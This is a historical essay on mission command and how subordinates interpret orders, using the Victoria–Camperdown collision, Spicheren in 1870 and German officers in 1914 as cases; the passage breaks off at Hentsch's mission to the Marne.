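# Military mission command and commander's intent as a model of interpretive obedience

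## What mission command is and how an order can be read

In mission command, a military commander states the result they want and its purpose, and leaves the method to the subordinate. Its opposite is detailed command, in which the commander prescribes the actions and leaves the subordinate little to decide. Most real command falls between the two.

An order is an instruction from someone with authority to someone with a duty to carry it out. Its scope is the actions, targets and resources it authorizes. Under mission command, an order also comes with a commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and the end state the commander wants, which guides subordinates when the plan fails. Suppose a captain finds his road flooded and his orders name no other. If he knows that the brigade is marching to get behind a retreating enemy, he can sensibly choose another road himself.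 Interpretive obedience means acting on what the commander meant an order to achieve, and not only on its words.

The U.S. Army's doctrine manual *Mission Command* (2019) traces the practice to the reforms that followed Napoleon's defeat of Prussia at Jena in 1806 (the manual gives 1809) and to Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857. The German drill regulations of 1888 made mission command official. The name Auftragstaktik, roughly "mission tactics", came into common use in the 1890s.

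### Why armies delegate

The simplest reason is that the subordinate can see things the commander cannot, such as that the bridge is down or that the enemy in front of him is stronger than the map suggests. The U.S. Army adds that no single person can keep up with the number of decisions combat requires. Moltke similarly complained that commanders who constantly intervene take over other people's work, ruin those people's effectiveness, and pile up more tasks than they can finish.

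Delay can also make an order out of date, because the order reflects the situation as its author knew it when he wrote. The American Field Service Regulations of 1905 addressed this problem in a passage that begins, "An order should not trespass on the province of the subordinate." Under the regulations, when an order will take long to arrive, or its author cannot foresee the circumstances, he should omit the detail, stress the object and leave the means open.

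Radio has shortened the delay, but the enemy can still do something nobody planned for. Moltke thought no plan could extend with any certainty past the first encounter with the enemy's main force, because each large engagement creates a new situation that calls for new measures.

In American doctrine, a commander who delegates authority remains responsible whatever his subordinates do. He therefore has a strong interest in knowing how they will interpret his orders.

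### Four ways to read an order

Take an invented order: hold this bridge until noon, so that the supply column can cross.

On a literal reading, the company follows the exact wording of the order. It holds the bridge until noon even if the last wagon crosses at ten. The officer needs little beyond an understanding of the language, and his commander can check his conduct against the text afterwards.

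On a purpose reading, he does what serves the purpose the commander stated or plainly had. The wagons have crossed, so the company can leave. That conclusion depends on his own judgment that nobody wanted the bridge for anything except the crossing.

On an informed-commander reading, the officer goes further and asks what his commander would order if he knew what the officer knows. Suppose that at nine o'clock scouts find the enemy gathering at a ford three miles upstream. The officer's order is still to hold the bridge, and doing so still helps the wagons, but a commander who knew about the ford might well send half the company there. The officer must now predict how a particular man would weigh facts he has not seen. He must also guess what that man already knows, and he can easily guess wrong. Headquarters may have heard about the ford an hour ago and already sent another company.

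On an idealized reading, the officer does what the commander would want if the commander were also fully rational and had reflected fully. Such a commander might see that the campaign is hopeless and that the wagons should be going the other way. Here the officer adds his own standard of good reasoning. If the real commander objects, the officer can always attribute the objection to insufficient reflection, so nothing the commander says will correct him.

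Doctrine usually calls for the purpose reading. It extends to the informed-commander reading when circumstances have changed since the order was given, because the U.S. Army wants subordinates to act on unforeseen developments, provided they do so to achieve the commander's intent. The Army calls this disciplined initiative. Doctrine does not extend to the idealized reading, because subordinates are bound by the intent their commander actually has.

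### The signal of 22 June 1893

On the afternoon of 22 June 1893, the British Mediterranean Fleet was steaming in two parallel columns off Tripoli, in what is now Lebanon, on its way to anchor. Vice-Admiral Sir George Tryon, the commander-in-chief, led six ships in HMS Victoria. To his left, Rear-Admiral Albert Markham, his second-in-command, led five in HMS Camperdown. Tryon wanted both columns to reverse course by turning towards each other and to finish 400 yards apart.

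The columns were six cables apart, which Marine Review, a trade paper, equated that July with 1,200 yards. (A New Zealand newspaper report, *The "Victoria" Court-Martial*, gives 1,440 yards, which does not fit a naval cable of 200 yards.) Each flagship needed a turning circle about 800 yards across. Two such turns side by side take up 1,600 yards and leave no space between the columns. Keeping the 400-yard gap between them brings the distance to 2,000 yards, or ten cables, the figure Victoria's staff commander gave in evidence, according to the South Canterbury Times' *The Victoria Court-Martial*. At six cables, the two tracks overlapped by 400 yards.

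The Spectator, a London weekly, reported on 8 July that Captain Maurice Bourke of the Victoria had urged Tryon to use a distance of eight cables and that Tryon had agreed. Tryon then ordered six. Bourke admitted to the court martial that he had also reminded the admiral of the 800-yard turning circle.

The signal book had no signal for the manoeuvre, so Tryon sent two. According to a minister in the parliamentary record, Hansard's *The Loss of the Victoria*, he used one to order the First Division to turn in succession 16 points, a half-circle, to port, and the other to order the Second Division to do the same to starboard. Gibson Bowles, a Member of Parliament, pointed out that the minister had left out the closing words, "preserving the order of the Fleet".

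Markham thought the movement impossible and held back the flag that would have shown he understood it. He meant to send Tryon his doubts by semaphore, but Tryon signalled first, asking what he was waiting for. Stung by this rebuke in front of the fleet, Markham turned. Bourke asked Tryon three times for permission to reverse the Victoria's engines, and later told the court that he would have done it without orders had Tryon not been present. The Camperdown rammed the Victoria's starboard bow, and the Victoria sank in about a quarter of an hour, killing 358 men, including Tryon.

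Read literally, the signal told Camperdown to put her helm over and come round to starboard, and this is roughly what she did. Her navigating lieutenant, Barr, testified that she could have turned in less than 600 yards by using her screws as well, but in the words of a press cable from the trial, *The Victoria Court-Martial*, that "would not have been performing the evolution". The wording was still open to argument. If "preserving the order of the Fleet" meant that the right-hand column must still be on the right after the turn, then one column had to pass around the other, and Markham could cite the text to support his later sworn claim that he had believed Tryon was going to circle outside him. Gibson Bowles argued exactly this in the Commons and got no answer.

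Markham could also have read the order by its purpose, as Tryon himself had authorized. In May Tryon had circulated a memorandum on the limits of obedience, which The Spectator summarized when it came out at the trial. Where "literal obedience" to an order would cause a collision with a friendly ship, captains were to avoid the danger, "while the object of the order should be attained if possible". The object on 22 June was to get the fleet heading the other way in close columns. Markham could have achieved this by letting Tryon's column turn first and following when the water was clear. He could also have kept his answering flag down. Another admiral had done that in 1890 when Tryon ordered the same turn in an exercise, and the moment for the turn passed without harm.

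Camperdown's captain, Charles Johnstone, gave a considered explanation of why nobody on her bridge used the memorandum, which The Spectator's *The New Doctrine of Discipline* reprinted on 22 July. He reasoned that an officer in command is presumably competent and has probably thought his order through, perhaps mathematically. If Tryon did intend to circle round the second division, any other move by Camperdown would have wrecked his plan and might have caused the very collision it was meant to avoid. Markham testified similarly that Tryon often explained a manoeuvre only afterwards, in his cabin, and that he himself had felt "no anxiety". That is hard to reconcile with Barr's evidence that all three officers were confident the turn was impossible, and that Markham remarked "We have got to do it; Tryon means it" while sending the crew to collision stations. The cabled summary may run separate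 moments together, but Markham would not have sent the crew to collision stations for a manoeuvre he trusted.

The informed-commander reading gives an odd result here because it normally assumes that the subordinate has facts the commander lacks, and Tryon already knew the distance between the columns, the ships' turning circle and the objection to the manoeuvre. Markham assumed instead that Tryon knew something he himself did not. He had some reason to. The Taranaki Herald's *Foundering of H.M.S. Victoria* reports that Captain Gerald Noel, who also doubted the signal, told the court that Tryon's manoeuvres were frequently obscure but never dangerous. So Markham did interpret his order, but he did it by assuming an unspoken plan that made the order safe to obey, when he might have tested whether it was safe.

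Nobody has established whether Tryon had such a plan. The common explanation is that he made a slip, perhaps mistaking the radius of the turning circle for its diameter. A rival view holds that he had set Markham a problem and expected Camperdown to keep clear by taking the outside track. Tryon's admission after the collision that it was entirely his own fault makes a slip more likely. If it was a slip, he knew the relevant facts but had not seen that the ships would collide, and a message from Markham might have alerted him. Telling a commander what he has missed is the safest way to find out what he would order if he knew. The message might still have failed, since Tryon had already dismissed queries from his own staff.

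A clearer case came minutes later, when Tryon, who thought his ship would stay afloat, signalled the rescue boats to turn back. Captain Jenkins of HMS Collingwood ignored him, and Collingwood's launch picked up more survivors than any other boat. To understand the admiral's intent, Jenkins only had to assume that Tryon did not want his crew to drown.

The idealized reading would instead have had Markham consider what Tryon would have wanted in full health (he had left the sick-list that morning, by The Spectator's account) and with time to reflect. In that state, Tryon would surely have cancelled the turn. He might also have decided that springing unexplained puzzles on captains was a poor way to teach them the initiative he wanted. The Marine Corps Association's *Nothing Wrong with 'Our System'* makes a related criticism, that he never built the cohesion between officers that initiative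 needs. The National Interest's *The U.S. Navy Shouldn't Forget the "Rules of the Game"*, following the historian Andrew Gordon, puts more weight on a service culture in which officers could not believe their admiral could be wrong. Markham was free to think either thing, but if he had acted on it by refusing to take part in such exercises until Tryon ran them better, he would have been taking over Tryon's command of the fleet.

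The court martial blamed the collision on Tryon's order and acquitted Bourke and the other survivors. It regretted that Markham had not signalled his doubts by semaphore. But *Digest of Cable News*, a newspaper column, reported the court's finding that blaming him for obeying orders would be fatal to the best interests of the service. The judges stressed that Tryon, the commander-in-chief, had been there in person. According to the Otago Witness' *The Victoria Disaster*, the press broadly accepted the finding but regretted that Markham had not dared to disobey.

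The Admiralty was harder on him. In a minute published in November, it said that the signal did not justify his belief about Tryon's intentions. It faulted both him and Johnstone for not acting sooner to prevent the collision but, as The Spectator noted with relief, did not support the idea that they should have disobeyed. That position is hard to defend, because the surest way to prevent the collision was to stop carrying out the order. Before the minute appeared, members of Parliament had asked whether a captain must refuse to obey an order that would cause a collision. According to Hansard, the minister declined to answer while the Admiralty was still considering the case.

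The Spectator made the best argument for Markham's obedience. It conceded that strict obedience would sometimes kill people, but claimed that private judgment would kill many more, because a junior officer cannot know what his superior is thinking and nobody can command a fleet whose captains act on their own doubts. It gave no figures for this, and it overstated what Tryon had proposed, since his memorandum covered danger to the ships and left the purpose of the order in force. Still, a subordinate who cannot see the sense of an order has often missed something, and Markham had good reason to think he had.

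That defence depends on the commander usually knowing better. Markham gave way because he thought Tryon was the better seaman. An officer who departs from his orders claims, at least for the moment, to know better than the commander who gave them, and he may claim to serve the commander's purpose when he has substituted his own. When does reading an order by its purpose remain obedience? Does the answer change if the reader is so much more capable than the commander that his doubts are nearly always right, and the commander cannot tell when they are wrong?

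## The Prussian army and the unordered attack at Spicheren, 1870

The court martial that spared Markham in 1893 thought it would be fatal to blame an officer for obeying. The Prussian army, though famous for its drill, had by then taught its officers for a generation that obedience could itself be a fault. Some of its generals never accepted this.

Popular accounts tend to credit mission command to one inventor or trace it to one date. Rosseels (2012), in *Moltke's Mission Command Philosophy in the Twenty-First Century*, calls Moltke the first military leader to recognize that one officer could no longer direct an army from a central position. Vandergriff (2018), in *How the Germans Defined Auftragstaktik*, dates the official existence of mission command to the drill regulations of 1888. The American historian Robert Citino describes an unbroken tradition from the seventeenth century to 1945.

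Stephan Leistenschneider wrote the first scholarly study of the origins of Auftragstaktik. According to Stahel's summary in *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, he concluded that it did not grow naturally out of Prussian military custom, and that the reforms after Jena gave it a starting point but did not produce it. Officers fought over it in what Leistenschneider calls a "paper war", which went on into the twentieth century.

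The drill manuals support his claim. Sonnenberger (2015), in *Initiative Within the Philosophy of Auftragstaktik*, finds that under the infantry regulations of 1812, skirmishers, who fought in loose order ahead of the main line, were already expected to use their own judgment. The 1847 edition, nearly twice as long, left the skirmishers' chapter unchanged but otherwise returned to mechanical formations. Real change came only in 1876, after the war with France.

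### The Cabinet Order of 1858

In 1858 Prince William became regent of Prussia and chose Albrecht von Roon, a fairly junior major-general, to reorganize the army. On 16 December William issued a Cabinet Order that officers later called the "Magna Charta of Independence". In it he complained about superiors who step in too early. He wrote that they take away their subordinates' "desire, love and joy of service" and keep them from learning independence. The superiors suffer too, because they keep doing their previous job when they should be training for a higher one. He made it the generals' duty to oppose "this evil".

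The passage that Stahel quotes does not permit disobedience, since an officer whose superior leaves him alone still has orders to follow. The bolder idea that an officer should sometimes disobey appears in an essay by Prince Friedrich Karl, who had been Roon's pupil and now commanded III Corps. He described how a high-ranking general rebuked a staff officer for calmly carrying out an order, telling him that the king had made him a staff officer so that he would know when to disobey.

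Friedrich Karl left out the circumstances, so nobody can tell what the order was or what harm came of obeying it. He told the story with pride, as something only the Prussian army would permit. Although it shows what some senior officers admired, it is poor evidence of what most officers did. Stahel points out that most officers' training and traditions still left them little room for discretion. As late as August 1870, General August von Goeben complained that people often said "No step without an order!" while he kept telling his generals to act independently.

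### What Moltke wanted in an order

Moltke turned the idea into practical guidance in the *Instructions for Large Unit Commanders* of 1869. Junior officers of the General Staff drafted the text, and he heavily rewrote the parts on general principles and on command before sending it to the king.

He advised commanders to order no more than is absolutely necessary and not to plan for situations that nobody can yet foresee. The higher the headquarters, the shorter and more general its orders should be. Each level below adds the precision it needs, and the last details are given by word of mouth. An army commander might therefore name a purpose, a district and a date, while a corps commander chose the roads and a division commander fixed the hour at which each regiment set off. Details set too high up are largely guesswork, and a wrong detail can do more damage than a missing one because somebody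 may obey it.

In the instructions, Moltke also told officers to use their own judgment when no order could reach them, because he thought it absurd for them to wait. But he required a commander who had lost contact with his superior to restore it, and he believed an officer was usually most useful to the whole when he carried out his superior's will.

In the lightly revised edition of 1910, the General Staff allowed commanders of smaller units to follow the old rule of marching towards the sound of the guns, but required higher commanders to consider first how their decision would affect the operation as a whole. The old rule is crude, but a commander can follow it without knowing the plan, because gunfire means that somebody is fighting and may need help.

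King William had already rewarded such conduct. At Königgrätz in 1866, the decisive battle against Austria, Constantin von Alvensleben led Guards troops into the fight without waiting for orders. William gave him the Pour le Mérite, Prussia's highest decoration for bravery, and by 1870 Alvensleben was commanding a corps. General von Bonin, by contrast, had permission to advance on his own but lost hours waiting for word from his direct superior.

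### Saarbrücken, 6 August 1870

France declared war in July 1870, and Moltke brought three armies to the frontier. First Army, about 60,000 men under General Karl Friedrich von Steinmetz, formed the right wing. Second Army, more than twice as large, stood in the centre under Prince Friedrich Karl. Third Army was farther south.

Sonnenberger describes the plan as an encirclement just inside the French border. Second Army would hold the French in front while First Army struck their flank and rear. Timing mattered because Second Army still had to come through the forest belt around Kaiserslautern and could not assemble beyond it before 6 August. On 3 August Moltke telegraphed Steinmetz to concentrate the next day towards Tholey, a small town well north of the river Saar, and stated the purpose: "Combined action of both armies in the battle intended."

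Steinmetz marched towards the Saar instead. His left wing moved onto the roads reserved for Second Army and cut off Friedrich Karl's advance troops from their main body. Moltke wrote in *The Franco-German War of 1870-71* that the supreme command had not intended the move, and that detachments of the two armies had to cross each other at Saarbrücken on the 6th.

Steinmetz followed neither the letter of the telegram, which would have taken him to Tholey, nor its purpose, which would have kept him back until Second Army was ready. In his defence, the telegram did not mention an encirclement, and Moltke's preference for short orders left much for the recipient to work out. However, the General Staff's later study of the campaign stressed that headquarters had explained its plan several times.

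Georg von Kameke's 14th Division, part of Steinmetz's army, reached Saarbrücken first, towards noon on the 6th. The French II Corps under General Charles Frossard, who had not waited for permission either, had left the ridge just behind the town the night before and dug in farther back, on the heights of Spicheren. Kameke decided to seize the empty ridge so that the columns behind him could cross the river safely, an aim any commander would have shared.

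Two Prussian cavalry squadrons on the ridge came under heavy fire from Spicheren. Cavalry scouts had reported that the French were retreating, and Frossard had just given up the ridge, so Kameke thought the troops opposite were a rearguard. He had been promised reinforcements, and he ordered an immediate attack.

Kameke was facing an entire corps. The Red Hill, in the centre of its position, was a cliff that Moltke called almost inaccessible, with steep woods on both sides. Moltke thought Kameke would certainly have waited for the rest of his division if he had known the enemy's strength. Instead, a single brigade opened the assault at about noon. Its commander, General von François, led his men up the cliff and died there, hit by five bullets.

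Help came from three different corps, one of which belonged to the other army:

| Commander | Army | What he did |
|---|---|---|
| Zastrow, VII Corps | First | Let the 13th Division go forward once he saw that Kameke was seriously engaged |
| Goeben, VIII Corps | First | Sent the whole 16th Division |
| Barnekow, 16th Division | First | Set out towards the gunfire before Goeben's order reached him |
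| Alvensleben, III Corps | Second | Ordered up every available unit |
| Döring, 9th Brigade | Second | Set out towards the gunfire before Alvensleben's order reached him |

By four o'clock Kameke's division was strung out over three and a half miles, with its left wing beaten back and its right in trouble. The leading troops of the 5th and 16th Divisions then arrived together, barely in time. A French counter-attack at five undid much of what they had gained, and the French gave way only in the evening, when Goeben's battalions had fought their way up through the Spicheren woods.

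The 13th Division, by contrast, kept to its orders that afternoon. At one o'clock, after marching nearly nineteen miles, it was little more than four miles from the French flank. Its advance guard moved a little closer at four o'clock. The woods apparently muffled the guns, the officers believed the fight was over, and the division camped at Völklingen, the place its corps commander had named before he could know there would be a battle. Moltke believed that a resolute attack by this division would have ended the fighting.

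He put the Prussian losses at 4,871 and the French at 4,078. (Sonnenberger gives 6,909 casualties, which does not fit, and elsewhere two Prussians for every Frenchman. That ratio is roughly right if one leaves out prisoners, who made up about half the French total.)

It is easier to call the officers who marched to the guns obedient than Kameke. Once he was in danger, Moltke would plainly have wanted somebody to rescue him, and the officers needed to know nothing else about Moltke's intentions. Kameke relied on the informed-commander reading, which failed him because he mistook a guess about a rearguard for knowledge. Yet each rescuer also made the battle bigger. A single division that had blundered into a strong position might have withdrawn with limited losses. Once parts of three corps were committed, that was no longer likely, and the Prussians were fighting a major battle that their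 supreme command had neither expected nor wanted that day.

The Prussians were also lucky in their enemy. By Moltke's account, they never matched the French numbers that day. Three more French corps stood nine to nineteen miles behind Frossard, but only two of the three divisions sent to help him arrived, both after the fighting had ended. If the French generals had behaved like Alvensleben, Kameke's attack might have destroyed his own division.

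### What Moltke made of it

Frossard withdrew in the dark, and the French main army began to fall back towards Metz before Moltke could close in on it. Sonnenberger blames Steinmetz's move for ruining the encirclement. The French still had about 200,000 men in front of the Moselle, and the Germans had to fight two more large battles and one small one before they trapped most of them in Metz.

Moltke's published verdict was forgiving. Critics had complained that the battle took place on badly chosen ground and upset more important plans. He conceded that nobody had anticipated it, but replied that "a tactical victory rarely fails to fit in with a strategic design." Spicheren had prevented Frossard's corps from withdrawing unharmed and put the Germans back in touch with the enemy's main force. He praised the comradeship of the Prussian generals and contrasted it with the indecision of the French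 commanders behind Frossard.

This is a weak defence of the decision to attack, since it rests entirely on having won. Moltke also wrote it long afterwards, in a history he began in the spring of 1887. There he said that before the battle he had been planning for a French stand behind the Moselle, and by that account Spicheren did little harm to his plans. Shortly after the war, however, he had criticized the frontier battles in a survey of the campaign's first weeks. Sonnenberger notes that the General Staff left out this criticism when it later used the battles as a teaching example. The earlier survey is probably the better guide to what Moltke had wanted in August 1870.

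The General Staff was tactful because it wanted officers to use their initiative without fear of what would be written about them later, and it was prepared to praise failures to encourage this. In the war of 1864 against Denmark, Friedrich Karl attacked the fortified crossing at Missunde a day early, although Moltke had warned that crossing there would be very difficult. He was repulsed with nearly 200 casualties, but the official study commended his enterprising spirit. However, because the official studies hardly criticized Steinmetz, officers could not learn the limits of initiative from his case.

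In the field Moltke was much less indulgent. Royal headquarters normally issued general directives and left the details to the army commanders, but after Spicheren it insisted on allocating the roads itself. On 11 August it moved up to St Avold, midway between First and Second Armies, and began ordering the movements of each corps separately. Third Army, which had not obstructed the others, kept its freedom. The General Staff later justified the tighter control as necessary to coordinate several armies at once, and the restrictions ended when that need passed.

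The unordered attacks continued after Spicheren. On 14 August VII Corps saw the French withdrawing and attacked. The nearest troops joined in unasked, and by evening there was another unplanned battle, at Colombey. Steinmetz tried to protect his independence by concealing where his headquarters was.

Steinmetz ruined his standing four days later at Gravelotte. Moltke's plan depended on a flanking attack by the Guard and the Saxons at the far end of the line. Before it had started, Steinmetz sent First Army against the French front, in what Sonnenberger calls an unnecessary slaughter. The king then placed him under Friedrich Karl for the siege of Metz. Steinmetz, who was seventy-three and had won three battles in 1866, would not defer to the prince. In September the king sent him home to a governorship. The quarrel was the immediate cause of his removal, but after Gravelotte he had few defenders.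 Kameke, by contrast, became minister of war in 1873.

### The argument over independence

The Russian general Karl Woide attributed the German victories in the campaign largely to the "officially recognized and obligatory independence of the subordinate leaders", according to Panagiotis Gkartzonikas, a retired Greek major general writing in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing*. Woide wrote that the French knew so little of this independence that it struck them like a newly perfected weapon. In a book that appeared in German in 1895, he argued that every army should make initiative a professional duty. He contrasted the successes of "intelligent insubordination" with the disasters that followed from obeying orders to the letter.

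But Woide also called initiative a double-edged sword and wanted defined limits on it, with the common purpose guiding every commander. He refused to equate it with attacking anywhere regardless of circumstances, or with marching to the sound of the guns. By that standard, Spicheren is an awkward example to use in favor of initiative. Despite his caveats, German critics came to think that their army had carried independence too far, and they partly blamed him.

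Opposition inside Germany came from officers known as the "normal tacticians", including Generals Wilhelm von Scherff and Albert von Boguslawski. They wanted standard forms of attack, binding on the whole army and practised in peacetime until every unit knew them. One adherent argued that even with excellent senior leaders and ideally trained junior ones, troops would achieve little unless they were used to certain formations and someone firmly regulated their fire. Officers could exercise their individuality only within those forms.

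Stahel thinks the normal tacticians' worry was reasonable. An infantry attack in the age of the breech-loading rifle needed mass and concentrated fire at one place and time, and they could not see how many officers deciding separately would produce it. They could have cited Spicheren, where battalions and companies became mixed up early in the fight and more so with every rush, while three generals arrived one after another and each took command. Moltke himself admitted that control became extraordinarily difficult. The normal tacticians also feared for discipline, and the conduct of some German generals in the Second World War later gave that fear some support.

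Their remedy is harder to accept. A standard attack would not have helped Kameke learn whether he faced a rearguard or a corps, or brought the 13th Division to the battlefield.

Some of the strongest supporters of independence shared part of the worry. Generals Sigismund von Schlichting and Wilhelm von Blume warned against treating the principle as an absolute law. They held that a subordinate's freedom should depend on the operational situation, and that his superior should sometimes restrict it. This seems the soundest of the three positions, and it matches what Moltke did in August 1870, when he controlled two armies closely and let the third act freely. But it leaves the superior to decide when to tighten control, and he may not realize he should have done so until a subordinate has started a battle.

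The 1888 regulations gave independence official backing. A battalion commander was to give his companies missions and let them choose the method. He could step in directly only when an obvious misunderstanding or mistake threatened to take the fight in an unintended direction. In the foreword, Emperor William II threatened officers with forced retirement if they restricted the freedom that the regulations deliberately left open. Breaches of the drill rules were to be punished, but anyone who misunderstood the part on battle was to be instructed.

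The normal tacticians kept up the theoretical debate, which Leistenschneider says ended in the years after the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War. The Germans studied both wars intensively and became convinced that modern firepower required dispersed troops and independent leaders. New regulations in 1906 finally made the lesson of the old story about the staff officer a rule.

They warned that an officer misunderstood responsibility if he made arbitrary decisions without regard to his part in the larger operation, or acted like a know-it-all instead of obeying. But where he had to conclude that the author of an order could not direct its execution properly, or that events had overtaken the order, he was obliged "not to obey or to alter the execution of orders received". He had to report what he had done and remained fully responsible for it.

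The second ground, that events have overtaken the order, matches the informed-commander reading but also makes acting on it a duty. The first ground is looser and, taken alone, could cover a superior whom the subordinate merely thought incompetent, although the warning about know-it-alls counts against that reading. Steinmetz would have failed on either ground, since nothing had happened by 4 August to make Tholey the wrong place to be. Kameke is harder to judge, because he had no order against attacking. He would have fared better under the regulations than the officers who camped at Völklingen, because the regulations also ranked inaction and neglect as worse than a mistake in the choice of means.

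## Two German officers who changed the plan in 1914

The German generals of 1914 had trained under regulations that obliged an officer to disregard an order that events had overtaken. In the first six weeks of the war, two officers used that kind of freedom with opposite results. General Hermann von François repeatedly ignored his orders in East Prussia, and his army won the battle of Tannenberg. Lieutenant Colonel Richard Hentsch, carrying spoken instructions from supreme headquarters, told an army within reach of Paris to retreat, and many Germans blamed him for the defeat on the Marne.

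### When a situation has changed enough

Today's German army has a stricter test than the 1906 regulations did, known as grundlegende Lageänderung, a fundamental change of situation. According to Sonnenberger, an officer may depart from his mission when the conditions or assumptions behind it no longer hold, he must act quickly, and he cannot get his superior's decision in time. He must still stay within his superior's intent and, as in 1906, report the departure and answer for it. To judge whether the change is big enough, he asks whether his commander would have given the same mission if the commander had known how things would develop.

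An officer who asks that question is using the informed-commander reading, and the other conditions limit when he may rely on it. If he has a working telephone, he can call his commander instead of guessing what the commander would say.

Sonnenberger also describes a looser case that German doctrine does not spell out, in which an officer meets an opportunity beyond what his superior imagined when setting the intent. Here too, the officer must act quickly and cannot reach his superior.

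Such a test is meant to let an army judge a departure from the plan before anyone knows how it will turn out. Nobody in 1914 had the test in this form, but an officer of the time would have recognized most of it.

### François in East Prussia

In August 1914 the German Eighth Army had to defend East Prussia with 173,000 men against 485,000 Russians, according to the online history *Battle Of Tannenberg*. The Russians came in two armies, separated by the Masurian Lakes. The Germans planned to let them advance deep into the province and defeat the armies one at a time. General Maximilian von Prittwitz, the Eighth Army's commander, ordered François and his I Corps to defend Königsberg, the provincial capital.

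François went forward to the frontier instead. On 17 August one of his divisions attacked the Russian First Army at Stallupönen. He had not told Prittwitz, who found out only when the corps asked for more artillery ammunition. Prittwitz ordered him to break off. In the best-known version of the story, François replied that he would do so when he had beaten the Russians. He drove them back, took 3,000 prisoners and then withdrew, and he suffered no consequences.

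François knew where his corps was and Prittwitz did not, which was the most important difference in what they knew. The Russians had come sooner than the Germans expected, but the plan was to let them in, so their early arrival was no reason to meet them at the border. German officers had already discussed at length whether to attack the Russians there while they were still deploying, and François had been in favour. Sonnenberger leaves open whether François mainly wanted to avoid giving up East Prussian soil, and whether he had thought about how his attack would affect the rest of the defence. Either way, he could have asked before he marched. He fails the test, and he seems to have acted on an argument that his commander had decided against.

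Three days later the Eighth Army attacked the same Russian army at Gumbinnen. New World Encyclopedia's *Battle of Tannenberg (1914)* says that François, apparently emboldened by Stallupönen, attacked too early and ruined the chance of surprise in a battle that ended with a German retreat. Sonnenberger counts Gumbinnen as a Russian defeat and blames the retreat on Prittwitz, who lost his nerve on hearing that the Russian Second Army had crossed the southern border. François's habit of attacking early therefore looks like a fault or a virtue depending on which side one thinks won.

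Prittwitz told supreme headquarters that he was falling back behind the Vistula, which meant abandoning the province. Headquarters called Paul von Hindenburg out of retirement to replace him, with Erich Ludendorff as chief of staff. They left a cavalry division to watch the Russian First Army and sent everything else against the Second Army, under General Alexander Samsonov. I Corps travelled by rail to face Samsonov's left flank.

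Ludendorff wanted François to attack the Russian flank at the village of Usdau on 26 August. François objected that much of his artillery and ammunition was still on the trains. Ludendorff insisted and, according to Sonnenberger, had to urge him twice. François took some outlying ground that day but put off the main assault until the 27th, when he had his guns, and Usdau fell within hours.

François knew the state of his corps better than anyone, but he had told Ludendorff about it, so both men had the same facts and weighed them differently. Ludendorff feared that the Russian First Army would march down on his rear, so he saw danger in each day of delay. François thought that infantry attacking without artillery would fail. Both wanted to break the Russian flank, and François, unlike Markham off Tripoli, said plainly what was wrong with the order. But after Ludendorff heard his objection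 and overruled it, François imposed his own timetable anyway. This did not meet the German test, because nothing had changed since the order and Ludendorff was within reach.

By the morning of 28 August, the Russian corps that François had beaten at Usdau was retreating south, away from the rest of Samsonov's army. But a division in the German centre had just suffered a costly defeat, so Ludendorff ordered François to turn north-east towards Lautern to bring I Corps in behind the Russians pressing the centre. François instead kept most of his corps moving east to Neidenburg, then strung it out along the road to Willenberg, across the Russians' line of retreat, so Samsonov's centre could not escape. The Russians lost between 70,000 and 90,000 men killed, wounded and captured in the battle, and Samsonov shot himself.

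Each man knew something the other did not. François could see that the Russian left had gone and the road to Neidenburg was open. Ludendorff had the reports from the centre and knew how badly it needed help. François could not tell from Neidenburg whether the centre would hold without him.

Whether François served Ludendorff's intent depends on which intent is meant. Ludendorff wanted to destroy Samsonov's army, and the cordon probably did that more completely than a march to Lautern would have. He also wanted to rescue his centre that day, and François left this to others. An officer can nearly always defend a departure from orders by appealing to the larger purpose, since almost any sensible move serves it somehow, but Ludendorff had chosen the smaller purpose because he thought it came first.

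The usual alternative, that François was following a plan of his own, is hard to prove. After the war Ludendorff, his staff officer Max Hoffmann and François all claimed credit for the encirclement, so none is a disinterested witness. François could also have wanted an encirclement without having a private plan, since German military writers had preached envelopment for half a century, as Edmonds (1922) noted with some scorn in *The Scapegoat of the Battle of the Marne, 1914*. Still, he was in contact with Ludendorff throughout and had a direct order that was only hours old. For that reason alone he fails the test, even if the open road to Neidenburg counts as the kind of unimagined opportunity that Sonnenberger describes.

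### How much the victory proves

The victory at Tannenberg made it very difficult to criticize François for disobeying orders. 1914-1918-online's *Tannenberg Myth* describes the victory as soon becoming compensation, for the German public, for the defeat on the Marne. That legend gave the army little reason to ask which of its generals had obeyed. Hindenburg got most of the glory. François got command of the Eighth Army in October but lost it in November, after sending Ludendorff a weaker corps than he had asked for. This was much the same behaviour that the victory had excused in August.

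Success is weak evidence that a departure was faithful, because it depends mostly on other things. The cordon worked because the German centre recovered and the Russian First Army stayed away, and François controlled neither. His line was also thin, and on 30 August a Russian force coming up from the south briefly retook Neidenburg behind it. Bröckermann (2024), in *Hindenburg, Ludendorff, and the Battle of Tannenberg 1914*, describes Tannenberg as many smaller and larger fights under one name, which makes it harder to credit the result to one man's disobedience. Even if François had caused the whole victory, that would show only that he was right about the Russians, not that he was carrying out Ludendorff's wishes.

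The result is some evidence about an officer's decision when he has said beforehand what he expects. At Usdau, François predicted that he would need his guns, and with them he won quickly. Nobody tried the attack without them, so only half of his prediction was tested. At Stallupönen he told nobody anything beforehand, so there was no prediction to test. A defeat is also poor evidence that an officer was unfaithful, because a faithful officer can lose.

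Whatever the outcome of their actions, Sonnenberger excludes commanders like François from his account of legitimate initiative, describing them as men who would not accept a supporting role or interference from above. He thinks the army had learned to tolerate them through the Prussian habit of praising independence. He adds that they would all have claimed to be using their professional judgment, but he leaves open how far they bent incomplete information to fit what they already wanted to do.

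### The mission to the Marne

The younger Helmuth von Moltke, nephew of the field marshal, was trying to direct seven armies in France from Luxembourg. By the first week of September, the right wing of the German advance had passed east of Paris, with Alexander von Kluck's First Army on the outside and Karl von Bülow's Second Army next to it.

A French attack from Paris drew Kluck westward to the river Ourcq while Bülow fought facing south. A gap of about 30 miles opened between their armies, and the British Expeditionary Force was marching into it. Moltke was more than 150 miles from Kluck's First Army. Edmonds puts the delay on wireless messages at eight to twelve hours, while Sonnenberger (2014) writes in *Mission Command During the War of Movement in World War I* that it reached twenty-four hours by the end. By the morning of 8 September, Moltke had heard nothing from either army for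 two days.

Moltke decided to send somebody. A colonel volunteered, but Moltke chose Hentsch, the head of his foreign intelligence section, who had visited both headquarters three days earlier. Such missions were normal. Edmonds writes that in the war of 1870, staff officers from supreme headquarters were expected to explain orders and, if necessary, give them, because they were supposed to know the chief's mind.

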